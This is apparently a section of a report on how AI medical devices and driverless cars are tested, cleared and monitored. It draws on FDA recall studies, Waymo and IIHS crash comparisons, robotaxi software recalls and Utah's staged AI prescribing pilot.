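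The figure of three also reflects a demanding standard. A program that measures the volume of a heart chamber can, like a thermometer, be useful and safe without a trial showing that it prolongs lives, as long as its measurements are right. But clearances leave gaps even for these devices. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI programs that measure plaque in the heart's arteries, found less favourable evidence on whether different companies' programs agree than on whether one program copes with different scanner settings. It concludes that clearance certifies that a program is equivalent to an earlier device, called a predicate, but not that current products agree with each other or benefit patients.

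The FDA has methods that it accepts for testing image software, but for a large share of the devices, outsiders can't establish whether those tests predict performance in a hospital. Mesko found no authorised device that uses generative AI, so a company that wants to sell one has no earlier example to follow. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) was still asking the public how it should evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

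### Recalls

If the tests were poor, some of the devices should have failed by now. Lee and colleagues matched 950 devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty (6.3%) had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. A recall often means a correction rather than a withdrawal. The makers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, the kind of fault a test before release should find.

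Recalls of AI devices come early. In a survival analysis by Lee and colleagues, which allows for how long each device had been on sale, about 3.4% of devices had a recall in the first year, another 3.1% over the next two years together, and 1.7% over the two years after that. The first-year rate was therefore about twice the yearly rate of the next two years. Lee and colleagues also stress that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. That comparison is weaker evidence, because more than half of the AI devices had been on sale for under three years and had no chance of a late recall.

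Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, with odds 2.8 times as high (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). The link is less clear in a later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which followed the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues and found 43 recalled. Of the devices without a clinical study, 7.8% were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one, but most of that difference disappears once other features of the devices are taken into account. For a typical device with no safety reports, the estimated chance of a recall within a year is 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty around both estimates is much larger than the gap between them.

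Hardware may be one reason. Of the 43 recalled devices, 29 combined software with equipment such as a scanner. Devices of this kind had a recall rate of 12.1%, against 2.1% for software sold by itself. Some of their recalls presumably concerned a cable or an overheating part, which has no bearing on whether anybody tested the AI properly. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, but not for whether the device included hardware.

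Ren and colleagues also found that the problems most often reported for recalled devices involved how people used them. A laboratory test of the model alone would miss many of these.

The low number of recalls is mildly reassuring, but it does not show how often devices make errors, because someone must notice a fault before it can lead to a recall. If a program overlooks a small tumour, the doctor may see it anyway, or nobody may see it until the next scan a year later, when few people would think to blame the software. A device that misses one tumour in ten may also never be recalled if its documentation states that miss rate.

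Direct checks in hospitals are more informative. In one such check, the Epic Sepsis Model, which more than half of US hospitals used, missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. The model reached hospitals without FDA clearance, so it is better evidence for checking products in use than for weak clearance, which is how Abulibdeh and colleagues present it. The researchers who ran the check compared the model's scores with patient records, which a hospital could do for many of its own models.

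### Permission to drive without a driver

No US agency approves cars, including driverless ones, before they go on sale. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, kept the steering wheels and pedals in its taxis, so it could use cars that already met the federal standards.

The states added their own rules. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issued separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. The Public Utilities Commission then decided whether a company could charge passengers. To get a deployment permit, a company had to describe its testing and certify that, based on the results, it was satisfied that its cars were safe. Arizona asked for little more than a written statement that a company met certain conditions, and Texas required no permit when Waymo began driving in Austin.

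None of these authorities required companies to demonstrate a crash rate below a set maximum. In August 2023, Waymo and its rival Cruise had the same permission to carry paying passengers in San Francisco at any hour without a driver. Waymo went on to compile a good record, but California had suspended Cruise's permits by the end of October.

### How often the cars crash

Waymo publishes the best data. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company compares the number of crashes they were in, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

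| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Rate per million miles, Waymo and human | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 and 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 and 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 and 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's percentages. The intervals account for chance variation in those counts but not for uncertainty in human drivers' crash rates, so they are somewhat too narrow. The count of three serious crashes could also be too low, because Waymo relies on police reports for this category and leaves a case as "unknown" until it has one.

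The human benchmark takes more work to calculate than Waymo's crash rate. Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same areas. They keep only passenger vehicles on the types of road where the taxis operate, so the results don't cover freeways. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Finally, they raise the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

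Each step involves a choice that could favour the company. Without the last step, the correction for unreported crashes, the human injury rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

An outside study supports the overall result. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, analyzed the crash reports that companies filed with the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, then kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. For example, they excluded scraped undercarriages but included any crash that set off an airbag. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human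 drivers would have had. Allowing only for chance, the same kind of calculation as in the table puts the true reduction between about 59% and 75%. There were 81% fewer injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

The two sources agree less closely on individual cities. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, whereas Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures measure different outcomes over different years. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is also high, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. Some of that difference reflects streets that are harder to drive, but the San Francisco percentage is still less reliable than the overall one. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than human drivers' rate, based on few miles.

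Peer-reviewed comparisons cover fewer miles, and Waymo's employees wrote the main ones. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) reported that the cars had about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended the work to 56.7 million miles. The reduction was largest at intersections, where the cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles (95% interval 87% to 99%). Waymo's current figure for those crashes is still 96%, after almost five times as many miles.

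The first 7 million miles predicted the next 260 million rather well, even though the company moved into new cities and changed its software many times. This is valuable evidence because almost no other test described so far has been compared with later results in real use. But the early miles were themselves real use, so the result doesn't directly show that the laboratory tests and simulations before them were predictive.

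The results also leave several things open:

- The average human driver includes people who are drunk or half asleep. A fleet can beat that average and still do worse than a sober, attentive driver.
- Deaths are too rare to compare with confidence. Waymo's mileage is now close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that figure assumes no deaths and one unchanged system. People have died in crashes involving Waymo cars, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles.
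- Only one company is covered. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, another robotaxi company, but neither had to report its mileage, so nobody outside can calculate a rate.

Because mileage data are missing, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the proportion of crashes of each type. Across all reporting companies, the pattern is consistent with Waymo's finding of fewer intersection and single-vehicle crashes. But these proportions don't show how often a fleet crashes, so a fleet with a reassuring mix could still have far too many crashes.

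### Faults that earlier tests had missed

A low average crash rate can hide particular faults, and several were discovered only on public roads. The worst involved a Cruise taxi in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of the taxi, which also hit her and then stopped. The software mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision, but nobody had made sure that the car would recognise a person trapped underneath. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars, and its owner, General Motors, later gave up the robotaxi business.

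Waymo's recalls concerned less serious events:

- In February 2024, it recalled software after two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and the software wrongly predicted where it would go.
- In June 2024, the cause was a car that had driven into a telephone pole.
- In May 2025, it was a series of minor collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers.
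- In December 2025, it was cars that passed school buses while children could be getting on or off.

The pickup truck case shows why a fleet's miles are not independent trials. Two copies of one program made the same mistake a few minutes apart, which two human drivers probably would not have done. The shared program also means that a company can correct every car with one update, but a faulty update would reach every car too.

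The school bus cases are more worrying for anyone who relies on crash rates, because nobody was hurt in the cases that led to the recall and so they didn't appear in the crash comparison. Austin's school district found the problem through cameras on its buses, and it reported further cases after Waymo had updated the software to prevent them. A fleet can drive hundreds of millions of miles with few injuries and still break a rule meant to prevent rare but severe injuries.

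These recalls show that the permitting process and Waymo's own tests missed some faults worth fixing, even in the fleet with the best published record. They don't show that Waymo tested carelessly, since any system that drives this far will meet situations that no engineer anticipated, and the cars still crashed much less than human drivers do.

### Releasing a product in stages

Waymo didn't have to prove its crash rate before launching its driverless service, because it started small. It opened the service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Kusano and colleagues describe the service itself as one part of a "safety determination lifecycle", in which the company keeps assessing the system after release.

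Utah is trying a more formal version with prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026, Becker's Hospital Review) reported that the state had approved an AI system from the company Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments to new patients. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Utah added two other pilots at about the same time, for prescription refills and for care plans in pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

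A little arithmetic shows what each stage can do. By the formula for trials without a failure, a system that gets through n cases probably has a failure rate below 3/n, so over the next m cases it could still fail up to about this many times:

possible failures in the next stage = 3 × m / n

If the physicians find nothing wrong with the first 100 prescriptions, the error rate is probably below 3%. At a 3% error rate, 12 of the next 400 patients could get a wrong prescription before anyone checks it. If all 500 prescriptions turn out well, the error rate is probably below 0.6%. By the same formula, a type of accident that Waymo's taxis had not had in their first 7.1 million driverless miles could have happened about 21 times by the time they reached 56.7 million.

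Each stage provides the evidence for the next, and the harm stays limited as long as the company expands gradually and a failure is bearable. A wrong acne cream may cause a rash, and the patient can stop using it. Utah can accept 12 such mistakes to learn how well the system works, but it would be unreasonable to accept 12 wrong doses of a heart drug on the same evidence.

Gradual release makes up for weak advance testing only if somebody is looking for failures and checks enough cases each week to find them. If the system makes a mistake in one prescription out of 200 and physicians check 20 a week, they will see a mistake about once every ten weeks. Somebody also has to decide beforehand how many mistakes would stop the expansion, or a company with growing sales will be tempted to explain each one away.

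Current monitoring falls short in both industries. IIHS concluded that federal crash data aren't good enough for continuous monitoring if driverless cars are deployed on a large scale. For medical devices, the FDA depends largely on makers and hospitals to report problems, and Ren and colleagues call for a unified surveillance system. If further work confirms that less rigorous routes to market lead to more problems, they also suggest that hospitals wait for robust evidence before adopting a new device widely. Lee and colleagues would go further and let a clearance lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. Clearance would then happen in stages, and makers would have a reason to collect the evidence that so many devices now lack.

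#### Where one failure is too many

The method doesn't work when a single failure can kill hundreds of people. Suppose an airline industry with 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, introduces a learned component that should fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion hours. The component actually fails a hundred times as often, once in 10 million hours. On average, the fleet would fly for more than three years before the first failure, and monitoring would detect the problem only through a crash. A smaller first stage would make the wait even longer.

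Engineers can still release such a component in stages if they limit what it is allowed to do instead of how many units are in use. It can run without controlling anything, like the robot camera in the proposed factory trial, or it can advise a pilot who has time to disagree. Engineers can also count lesser errors that happen often enough to measure, such as the camera detecting a runway two seconds late. But to estimate the crash rate from these errors, they need to know how often a late detection leads to a crash, and a new component has no history that would show this.

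Evidence is even harder to gather for nuclear plants. There are few plants to learn from, and a protection system that shuts down a reactor may have to act only a few times in its life. Running a machine-learned version beside the existing system for years would mostly record normal operation and give very little evidence of how it performs when a shutdown is needed.
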